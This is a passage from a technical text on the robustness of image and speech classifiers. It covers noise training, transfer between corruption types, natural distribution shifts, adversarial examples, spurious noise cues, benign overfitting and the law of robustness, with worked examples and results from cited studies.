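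The researchers then trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. Training on uniform noise helped equally little with salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look much alike to people.

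Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Two further networks were each trained on eight distortions, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Both performed well on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it. One plausible reason is that uniform noise, unlike salt-and-pepper noise, leaves no intact pixels from which a network could infer the damaged ones.

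How much a model gains from training on noise can depend even on the file format of the test images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a network on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. When they added the same kind of noise to test photographs in memory, noise training raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the published ImageNet-C files, which have Gaussian noise but are compressed as JPEGs, it raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. A developer whose users send JPEG files should therefore compress the noisy training images too.

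### Coarse patterns and fine detail

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for some of these successes and failures. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves carry gradual changes in brightness, while high-frequency waves carry fine texture. The low frequencies are much stronger in natural photographs, but Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it obscures fine detail the most.

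Training with noise makes a model rely more on coarse patterns, as the attenuation formula for regression illustrates. Suppose a linear model uses two independent patterns, a coarse one with standard deviation 10 and a fine one with standard deviation 1, and noise with standard deviation 2 is added to each. The best weight on the coarse pattern shrinks to 96% of its noise-free value, and the best weight on the fine one shrinks to 20%. Relying more on coarse patterns should help when a corruption mainly damages fine detail, and hurt when it mainly changes broad patterns, as fog and low contrast do.

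Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five severities. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations, and the researchers removed brightness and contrast changes from it.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 97 |
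| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 86 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57 | 80 | 76 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 85 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 95 |
| Low contrast | 82 | 57 | 95 |

Training with Gaussian noise helped a great deal against impulse noise, so the complete failure to transfer between two kinds of noise that Geirhos and colleagues observed does not always occur. Noise training also helped against frosted-glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels at random, but it slightly lowered accuracy under motion blur. Noise-trained models lost accuracy under fog and low contrast, as the frequency account predicts.

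For a more direct test, the researchers added one wave pattern at a time to the images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network was much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest.

Training on low-frequency noise made a network less accurate on foggy images. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Training a network on this noise lowered its accuracy in the densest fog from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail, but not coarse patterns, because coarse patterns hold most of the information in a photograph. The result also shows that two disturbances can match in frequency and still affect a network very differently.

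Recent work supports the account but adds conditions. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), adding patches of Gaussian noise during training made an image model more robust to high-frequency corruptions, including every type of noise tested. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies tasks in which texture identifies the class. Even the mildest fog lowered accuracy by up to 70%, because the networks relied on coarse, low-frequency patterns that happened to correlate with the correct class. Removing low frequencies from the images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Training with noise would probably be the wrong approach for such tasks, because it makes a network rely more on coarse patterns. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its data,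 training method and design.

### Similar and dissimilar corruptions

Frequency is only one way in which two corruptions can resemble each other. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measure similarity with a network trained on ordinary images. They record how a distortion changes the values in the network's last hidden layer, averaged over many images. If f(a) is this average change for a training distortion a, and f̄ is the average for a test corruption, the distance between training and test is

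min ‖f(a) − f̄‖ over the sampled training distortions a.

The formula uses the closest training distortion instead of the average one because a few similar examples can be enough. When the researchers trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

They then trained networks on 512 combinations of nine simple operations, such as shifting an image or changing its colours. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6. None of the combinations included motion blur, but those that shifted the image made the networks more robust to it. The training method, like AugMix, overlays altered copies of a picture, and copies in slightly different positions look like a blur. Excluding the test corruptions from training by name therefore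 doesn't ensure that they differ from the training data.

Mintun and colleagues tested how much of the reported progress depended on such resemblance. They built 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. The table shows error rates in percent. DeepAugment creates training images by passing photographs through an image-processing network with distorted weights and internal values.

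| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| Noise from a second, adversarial network | 48.8 | 53.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch noise lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new corruptions. AugMix kept more than half of its benefit on the new corruptions, probably because its distortions are more varied and so more likely to include something similar. Networks that were robust for other reasons, such as their design, did not consistently do worse on the new corruptions, which suggests that these corruptions are not simply harder.

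The distance measure has flaws. It treats one of the new corruptions as unlike ImageNet-C, although that corruption closely resembles ImageNet-C's impulse noise. Every training method helped against this corruption. Without it and a checkerboard pattern, training with patch noise would have had an error of 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) trains a second version of its classifier without the zooming and brightness changes that resemble its tests, and bases its conclusions about robustness on that version. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) tests a method that adds noise inside a network and shapes it to match the effects of a particular corruption. The method's protection carried over to a limited degree among corruptions that add noise or change brightness,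 most of all between Gaussian and impulse noise, but hardly at all for rotation or motion blur.

It is difficult to find a corruption that is missing from the training data of models trained on web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found web images resembling the noise, blur and compression in ImageNet-C. They designed six distortions meant to be less familiar, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them. Most models did much worse on these distortions than on ImageNet-C, but the best models matched or beat the best people. The human advantage that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 therefore no longer holds against the best models, even on these distortions.

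### Natural changes

Natural changes are harder to study than corruptions because researchers can't apply them at a chosen severity. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore tested 204 ImageNet models on existing sets of unmodified images. One of these, ImageNetV2, is a newer set of photographs that researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for the original test set.

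Models with higher clean accuracy also tend to do better on shifted data, so Taori and colleagues measure robustness relative to this trend. Effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. The researchers estimate it by converting both accuracies to log-odds and fitting a straight line.

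Suppose a shift lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.6 for ordinary food apps. An app with 80% accuracy on clean photographs should then reach 68.7% on the shifted ones, and an app with 90% should reach 83.2%. If app A falls from 80% to 75% and app B from 90% to 76%, their effective robustness (actual minus expected accuracy) is +6.3 and −7.2 points, respectively. App B is still one point more accurate on the shifted photographs.

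A method can improve effective robustness (ρ) without being useful. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change a method causes in accuracy on shifted data. In one test on neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on the shifted data by an average of 8.5 points.

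On ImageNetV2, the trend predicted the accuracy of ordinary models almost perfectly, and few other models did much better than it predicted. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much more data was the main thing that helped, though not always and not by much. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, was a better predictor than average robustness to all of them, but models trained on those corruptions still gained little on natural shifts.

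*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) disputes the broader conclusion that artificial distortions don't help with natural changes. The researchers collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They also ran tests on the artistic images of ImageNet-R and on Google Street View photographs of shopfronts. The table shows error rates in percent for ResNet-50. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor.

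| Training | Artistic images | Shops in North America (as in training) | Shops in France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

Combining AugMix and DeepAugment lowered the error on artistic images to 53.2%. No method helped much on images from France, where the error roughly doubled. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied distortions mainly make networks less dependent on texture, which helps with paintings and embroidery but not with unfamiliar architecture. Speckle noise alone helped only slightly with the artistic images and raised the error on both sets of shop images.

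The two groups disagree mainly about what to conclude from the measurements. Taori and colleagues also found that the combined method had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the artificial and natural changes look alike. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs without added noise or blur, so there is little reason to expect noise training to help there. Its difficulty may also be partly an artefact of how it was constructed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting for statistical biases in its construction reduces the drop in accuracy from 11–14% to 3.6%.

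Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how artificial corruptions and real conditions affect models that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. All the models were trained on the same set of street scenes. Their average scores under 15 artificial corruptions correlated at 0.76 with their scores on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.87 between artificial and real snow, 0.35 between artificial and real fog, and 0.27 between the brightness corruption and real night. The low correlation for night is to be expected, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

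The overall figure of 0.76 is consistent with the 0.24 of Taori and colleagues. Agnihotri and colleagues compare raw scores, and a generally better model scores higher in both tests, whereas Taori and colleagues remove that effect. Artificial corruptions can therefore help a developer choose between models for bad weather, but a high correlation doesn't show that training on artificial snow would improve a model in real snow.

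Training on images that more closely resemble the expected change may work better. *CNS-Bench* (2025) retrained a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of ImageNet photographs and synthetic images with shifts. The model's accuracy improved on a real shifted dataset and did not decline significantly on ImageNet.

### Worst-case changes and natural ones

Random noise and worst-case changes are closely linked, at least for Gaussian noise. For a classifier with a flat boundary, Ford and colleagues work back from the error rate μ under noise of level σ to the margin d:

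d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

A standard Gaussian variable falls below Φ⁻¹(μ) with probability μ. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so a classifier with a 1% error rate under noise of σ = 0.1 has a margin of only 0.23. Noise at that level has a length of about 5.5 in a CIFAR-10 image.

To test this on real networks, the researchers found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time for each image, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances to these errors were close to those the formula predicts. Adversarial examples are therefore about as near as expected, given how often the networks fail under random noise.

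The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends the argument to boundaries of any shape. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A classifier can therefore keep most noisy copies far from errors only if it very rarely makes errors under noise.

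Noise training and adversarial training both improved robustness to noise and to attacks, but neither protected against everything. On images with the greatest loss of contrast, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with 86% for an ordinary one. The link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks depends on the noise being Gaussian, and low contrast changes an image in a very different way.

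Worst-case distance can also be a misleading guide to how far to trust a single prediction. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give the example of an insurer that rejects a customer and wants to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. The usual approach is to report the decision's margin. They propose describing the errors that could really occur and calculating the probability that those errors change the prediction.

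Measuring robustness by distance and by probability can rank predictions in opposite orders. Suppose prediction A changes if one sensor is off by 1 unit, and that sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.2. Prediction B changes only if another sensor is off by 2 units in one direction, but that sensor's error has a standard deviation of 2. By distance, B is twice as robust. But an error large enough to change B occurs 16% of the time, while changing A takes an error of more than five standard deviations.

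Even with identical sensors, a model whose nearest error is further away can change its prediction more often under random noise. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the only boundary is at distance 1 on one side, the prediction changes 16% of the time. With boundaries at distance 1.1 on both sides, it changes 27% of the time.

Scher and Trügler estimate the probability by sampling many possible errors, so their method doesn't need access to the model's internals. It suits only models with few inputs, and it measures stability, not accuracy. The result also depends on describing the real errors correctly, which is difficult for anything as varied as weather.

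### When the noise gives away the answer

Noise training assumes that the noise is unrelated to the correct answer. In collected data the two may be related, for example if a clinic records the patients and a university laboratory records the healthy volunteers. A classifier can then learn to separate the groups by the noise in each site's recordings instead of by signs of the illness.

Amiri, Biswas and colleagues created this problem deliberately in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (October 2026). They took 5,531 clean speech recordings in four classes (angry, happy, sad and neutral) and added a different background noise to each class, from a kitchen, a park, a meeting or a cafeteria. They then trained a classifier on top of wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model. The score is the average of the four per-class accuracies, so guessing would give 25%. A classifier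 trained and tested on clean speech scored 59.3%.

The table shows scores in percent at signal-to-noise ratios of 10 and 20 decibels; the noise is louder at 10. The noisy test recordings have the same link between background and emotion as the training data.

| Training | 20 dB, noisy test | 20 dB, clean test | 10 dB, noisy test | 10 dB, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5 | 44.2 | 94.4 | 28.2 |
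| All other classes' noise added (exact noise) | 53.3 | 52.3 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| All other classes' noise added (estimated noise) | 48.0 | 47.8 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
| One other class's noise added (estimated noise) | 71.8 | 48.1 | 89.2 | 28.0 |

With ordinary training at 10 decibels, the classifier scored 94.4% on noisy speech but only 28.2% on clean speech, barely better than guessing. A developer who tested it only on recordings made in the same way as the training data would have missed this failure.

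The most effective remedy adds noise from every other class to each training recording. Before adding noise from recording b to recording a, the method multiplies the noise by √(Pₐ/P_b), where Pₐ and P_b are the power of the speech in a and b. This keeps the noise equally loud relative to the speech. For example, if the speech in a has four times the power of the speech in b, the amplitude of the noise doubles. Every recording then contains all four backgrounds, so the background no longer indicates the emotion. With the exact noise, the scores on noisy and clean speech were almost equal.

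In practice, nobody has a separate recording of the exact noise. Amiri and colleagues therefore estimated it from the pauses between words, which a program can locate automatically. This method closed the gap between the noisy and clean tests at 20 decibels but not at 10. It also makes the recordings noisier, especially as the number of classes grows.

Adding the noise of only one other randomly chosen class in each epoch avoided that drawback but left a large gap. The researchers suggest that the classifier learns to ignore the added noise, which keeps changing, and to use the original background, which stays the same. At 20 decibels, however, this method did as well on clean speech as adding all the estimated noises, so at that level its weakness would matter mainly if backgrounds in use were misleading.

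Removing the noise before training was worse. Amiri and colleagues cleaned the training recordings with two speech-enhancement programs. When they cleaned the test recordings with the same program, the classifiers scored between 75% and 85%, again well above 59.3%. The programs left traces that depended on the original background, and the classifiers used these traces. On clean speech, these classifiers scored only 28% to 36%.

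The safest way to collect noisy data is to record every class in the same places with the same equipment. If that is no longer possible, developers can test a classifier on only the pauses in speech recordings, where it should do no better than guessing. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, classifiers for speech disorders did considerably better on the parts of recordings without speech than on the parts with it. Developers can also cause a classifier to tell classes apart by their noise if they add noise to only one class, for instance to produce extra examples of a rare disease.

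## How is robustness related to overfitting?

Overfitting lowers a model's accuracy on new examples of the same kind as its training data, whereas a lack of robustness lowers its accuracy when inputs are noisy or atypical. The two problems overlap because a model whose predictions change sharply to fit random quirks in its training data may also react strongly to noise in new inputs, but even a model that does not overfit can lack robustness.

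### Accurate on new examples, fragile under noise

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity x, and the correct answer is 2x. Model A adds the two readings. Model B multiplies the first reading by 11 and the second by −9, then adds the results. When both sensors are accurate, both models output exactly 2x, so they make no errors on the training data or on new examples of the same kind.

If each sensor has independent noise with σ = 0.5, model A's mean squared error is 0.25 × (1² + 1²) = 0.5, and model B's is 0.25 × (11² + 9²) = 50.5. No amount of clean test data would reveal this difference. Training with noise would distinguish the models because it penalises squared weights, which favours small, equal weights. If x has variance 1, noise training gives each sensor a weight of 8/9, and the resulting model's mean squared error on noisy inputs is 0.44.

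Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, produced a similar gap in a neural network, using worst-case changes to the inputs. They made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to one image of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1. They then flipped some of the labels and trained the network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. With noise of variance 1, the test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates, while the error under attack rose considerably.

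### How noise prevents memorising, and when it goes too far

A flexible model can learn a wrong label by giving the wrong answer at one training example and the right answer everywhere around it. Training on noisy copies of the inputs makes this harder because the copies of neighbouring examples overlap. If a noisy copy could equally well have come from any of ten pizza photographs, one of them mislabelled as lasagne, the best output is a 90% probability of pizza.

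Adding noise to the training inputs prevents memorisation only if the noise is strong enough. If two examples are a distance D apart, Gaussian noise with standard deviation D/4 moves a copy of one past the midpoint about 2.3% of the time. With standard deviation D/10, this happens only about three times in ten million, so a large network can still memorise every label.

Noise also limits overfitting in models too simple to memorise anything, because it shrinks their weights. Suppose a developer fits a slope to ten examples of y = 2x, where the inputs have a mean square of 1 and the label noise has variance 16. Without noise training, the slope is right on average, but its expected squared error is 16/10 = 1.6. Noise training divides the slope by 1 + σ², which changes the expected squared error to

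(4σ⁴ + 1.6) / (1 + σ²)².

The first term comes from flattening the slope, and the second comes from the label noise. The result is also the mean squared error on new clean inputs, measured against the correct answers. With 1,000 examples, the 1.6 becomes 0.016.

| Noise variance σ² | Error with 10 examples | Error with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.0160 |
| 0.004 | 1.59 | 0.0159 |
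| 0.4 | 1.14 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.56 |

With ten examples, a noise variance of 0.4 lowers the error most, by 29%. With 1,000 examples, the same noise makes the error about 20 times larger, because there was little overfitting to prevent. With a variance of 4, the model underfits in both cases. It is too flat to follow the real relation, and 100 times as much data barely helps. These figures are for clean inputs, so a developer who expects noisy inputs may want to train with more noise than is best in the table.

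### Comparisons with weight decay and early stopping

Two common alternatives to noise training are weight decay and early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out examples stops falling. Zur, Jiang and colleagues (2009) compared the three on two-class problems in *Noise injection for training artificial neural networks* and tested an automatic way to choose the noise level. They found noise at least as effective against overfitting as the other two in simulations and in computer-aided diagnosis.

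The methods can also work together. In *Bootstrapping with Noise*, Raviv and Intrator (1996) trained networks on random resamples of the data with noise added. This worked best when they also used weight decay and averaged the outputs of several networks. In *K-Nearest Neighbors Directed Noise Injection in Multilayer Perceptron Training*, Skurichina, Raudys and Duin (2000) stress that the direction of the noise matters as well as its amount. They compared noise of equal strength in all directions with noise directed towards an example's nearest neighbours.

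Those studies date from when networks were much smaller. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, with and without regularisers, but did not test input noise.

| Random cropping | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100% | 89.1% |
| yes | no | 100% | 89.3% |
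| no | yes | 100% | 86.0% |
| no | no | 100% | 85.8% |

Randomly cropping the training images raised a network's test accuracy by about three points, while weight decay made almost no difference. Without either, the network was still fairly accurate on the test images, although it had fitted its training data completely. A large network can therefore do well on new examples even when it fits its training data exactly.

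### When robustness guarantees generalisation

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proved that a certain kind of robustness rules out serious overfitting. They divide all possible pairs of input and answer into K regions without looking at the training data. A learning algorithm is robust in their sense if the trained model's loss on any example differs by at most ε from its loss on a training example in the same region. If no loss exceeds M and the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between training loss and expected test loss is at most

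ε + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

For K = 100, n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.12. A classifier with a training error of 3% and ε = 0 would have a test error of at most 15%, with 95% confidence.

The proof first shows that, within a region, the loss on new examples differs from the loss on the training examples by at most ε. It then accounts for the possibility that the training data contain too many examples from some regions and too few from others. For instance, 1.3% of the training examples may come from a region with a probability of 1%. The second term limits the total effect of these discrepancies, which shrink as n grows.

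For a classifier, ε is zero if every training example is at least γ from the decision boundary and the input space is divided into cells less than γ across, with each cell split by class. The loss is then constant in every region that contains a training example. But the number of regions grows quickly with the number of input variables. Dividing each of two variables into ten intervals gives 100 cells, while doing the same with six gives a million. With 10,000 examples, the second term of the bound would then be about 12, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

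*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) reduces this problem with a bound that depends only on the training examples, and reports far smaller values on common datasets. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that the converse of the theorem does not hold, since a model that generalises well need not come from a robust algorithm. However, Xu and Mannor prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation.

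The theorem does not cover shifted data, because its second step assumes that test examples are as likely as training examples to fall into each region. For example, the earlier speech recogniser is more accurate for men than for women, so its error rises when more of the speakers are women. This can happen even if the loss is constant within each group, so that ε is zero. More training data with the same mix of speakers would not prevent it. Noise can have the same effect by moving inputs into regions with few or no training examples.

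### Fitting random labels exactly

Zhang and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. A network with 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.8% on the test images, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the smaller network still fitted every training label, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

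These networks clearly could memorise their data, so they don't fit a traditional explanation of generalisation, which is that a model is too simple to memorise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that a learning algorithm can generalise well without choosing from a simple class of models.

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when fitting noisy labels exactly does little harm to a linear model's predictions. When a model has more weights than training examples, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. The paper studies the shortest one, which predicts almost as well as the best possible linear model if the inputs vary slightly in far more unimportant directions than there are examples. The fit can then spread the label noise thinly over those directions.

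Suppose the correct answer is x₁, which has variance 1, and the labels contain noise of variance 1. There are 100 examples, and the model also receives 10,000 irrelevant inputs, each with variance 0.0001. The shortest weight vector that fits every label gives x₁ a weight close to 1. On new clean inputs, the model's mean squared error against the correct answers is about 0.02. Half comes from the error in the weight of x₁ and half from the irrelevant inputs.

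The fit is much less harmless when the inputs are noisy. Each irrelevant weight is small, but the squares of all the weights add up to about 100. If every input has noise with σ = 0.1, the noise adds about 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 to the mean squared error, compared with 0.01 for a model that uses only x₁. Worst-case changes also do more damage, because a change of length r can now move the output by 10r instead of r. (The random noise here is ten times the irrelevant inputs' own standard deviation. Noise at 10% of each input's standard deviation would do hardly any extra damage.)

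*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds more generally that the worst-case error can grow without limit even when the true function is robust, and attributes this to fitting the label noise. The example shows how this happens. There, x₁ gets nearly its full weight only if the total variance of the irrelevant inputs is small compared with the number of examples. But the smaller that variance is, the larger the weights on those inputs must be to fit the label noise.

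*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that overfitting in linear regression is generally harmful when no linear model describes the true relation correctly, as is common with real data.

### Good classification from a failed regression

An exact fit can predict classes well and numbers badly. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, explain why with two quantities. Suppose the true answer is a single Gaussian input of variance 1, and its sign determines the class. The fitted model multiplies that input by S, the "survival", and the other inputs add an error with standard deviation C, the "contamination". Then

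- regression error = (1 − S)² + C²
- classification error = ½ − (1/π) arctan(S/C).

Low regression error requires S close to 1 and C close to 0, while low classification error requires only a large ratio of S to C. With S = 1 and C = 0.1, the regression error is 0.01 and the classification error is 3.2%. With S = 0.1 and C = 0.01, the classification error is still 3.2%, but the regression error is 0.81, not much better than the 1.0 from always predicting zero.

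Muthukumar and colleagues studied a model with a few strong inputs and many weak ones as the number of examples grows. If the strong inputs account for enough of the total variance, the regression and classification errors both tend to zero. If they account for less, the classification error still tends to zero, but the regression error tends to 1. If they account for even less, classification is no better than guessing. Randomly flipping fewer than half of the class labels does not change these limits.

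In the middle case, the regression model fits every training answer exactly but predicts values close to zero on new inputs, as if it had underfitted. A low training error is therefore even weaker evidence of good predictions on new inputs for a large regression model than for a large classifier.

### The fragility that wrong labels leave behind

Sanyal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, any classifier that fits wrong labels exactly is open to attack. Suppose the inputs lie in clusters of radius ρ, and each cluster contains only one true class. With enough training data, every cluster will contain at least one mislabelled example. A classifier that fits this example is wrong there, and every other input in the cluster is at most 2ρ away. An attacker who can move inputs by 2ρ can therefore make the classifier fail on all of them.

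The theorem applies even when few labels are wrong, provided there are enough training examples. For 100 equally common clusters and a 5% chance that the conclusion fails, it requires (100/η) ln(100/0.05) examples, where η is the share of flipped labels. That is about 76,000 examples if 1% of the labels are wrong, and 7,600 if 10% are.

The theorem does not extend to random noise. Sanyal and colleagues mention a classifier that is wrong only at the exact positions of the mislabelled examples. An attacker who knows those positions can use them to cause errors, but Gaussian noise would practically never hit one. Random noise causes errors only if the model is wrong across a region of some size, or if fitting the labels makes its output change sharply with the input everywhere, as in the linear example.

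Human labelling errors may also harm robustness less than the random flips in the theorem. In the experiments in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), they did less damage than uniformly random errors at the same rate, possibly because people tend to mislabel ambiguous inputs, which are already near a boundary.

Adversarial training makes a network less likely to fit wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST digits. An ordinary network fitted all the labels, whereas an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. But with 60,000 training images and ten classes, about 8,100 labels would have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

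Adversarial training also failed to fit some correctly labelled atypical inputs, such as unusual-looking animals. A learning algorithm can't easily distinguish a rare kind of cat from a dog mislabelled as a cat, since each differs from the other examples with its label. Memorising the rare cat helps the model classify similar cats in the test data, but memorising the dog makes the model fragile. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that failing to fit atypical inputs is partly why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean test images, which fell in their tests from 95.3% to 81.6% under the strongest such training. Noise training may involve the same trade-off, because it averages isolated examples with their neighbours.

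### Overfitting in worst-case training

Ordinary networks often keep improving on test data after they have fitted their training data. In contrast, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks' error on attacked test images reaches a minimum partway through training and then rises, even as their error on attacked training images keeps falling. The table shows error rates on attacked test images when the attacker can change every pixel by a small amount (8 steps on a 256-step scale, or 4 for ImageNet). SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

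| Data | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the error was lowest shortly after the first planned reduction in the learning rate. Reducing the rate more gradually made the error curve smoother, but the error still rose after its minimum, and that minimum was higher. Larger networks did better overall but overfitted in the same way.

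Early stopping was the most effective remedy. With it, basic adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer method whose reported error was 43.4%. Penalties on the weights, Cutout and Mixup all reduced the overfitting, but with training run to the end, none of them beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled data could give better results, though these varied widely between epochs. The lowest errors in the table are slightly too low, because Rice and colleagues used the test data to choose when to stop.

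Early stopping probably helps partly because networks learn wrong labels last. In the experiment with a single 0 and a single 1, the network had separated the classes correctly by iteration 20 and had few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, it had also fitted the wrong labels and had many more adversarial examples.

Rice and colleagues did not study random noise, and a network may overfit less when trained with new random noise each epoch than when trained with worst-case changes to its inputs. A developer can check for overfitting by measuring the error on noisy held-out examples during training, because the error on clean ones may keep falling after robustness has begun to decline.

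### How large a smooth model has to be

If a model does fit label noise, how smooth can it be? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that the answer depends on its size. Suppose a model with p adjustable weights fits n examples with d inputs each, and its training error is clearly below the level of the label noise. Its Lipschitz constant L is then at least about

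√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise the error is. With n = 10,000 and d = 100, a model with 10,000 weights has enough weights to fit the labels, but L must be about 10. Lowering L to about 1 takes a million weights, or nd.

In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value at most inputs, so it is very unlikely to match random labels of +1 and −1. The probability that one such function fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension. A model with p weights can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). An exact fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

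In the linear example with 10,000 irrelevant inputs, p and d are equal, so the formula gives √100 = 10. The weight vector in the example also has length 10, although x₁ varies more than the theorem allows. Adding inputs to a linear model doesn't help, because p and d increase together.

For real data, Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an estimate of how many dimensions the images effectively have. For MNIST this gives 1 million to 10 million weights, while the networks that were robust in experiments had 200,000 to 3 million. For ImageNet they estimate 10 billion to 100 billion weights, far more than any network trained for robustness on it had at the time. They describe these comparisons as highly speculative.

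A large model is not automatically smooth. A small model can be smooth if it doesn't fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could avoid the law's size requirement by ending training once the error reaches the noise level. The law concerns the steepest slope anywhere, which matters for attacks. For small random noise, the average squared slope matters instead, and they note that a function can fit the labels exactly while keeping this average extremely small.

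Three results from 2026 extend the law:

- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units, at the cost of one logarithmic factor. For networks with three layers, some such limit is necessary.
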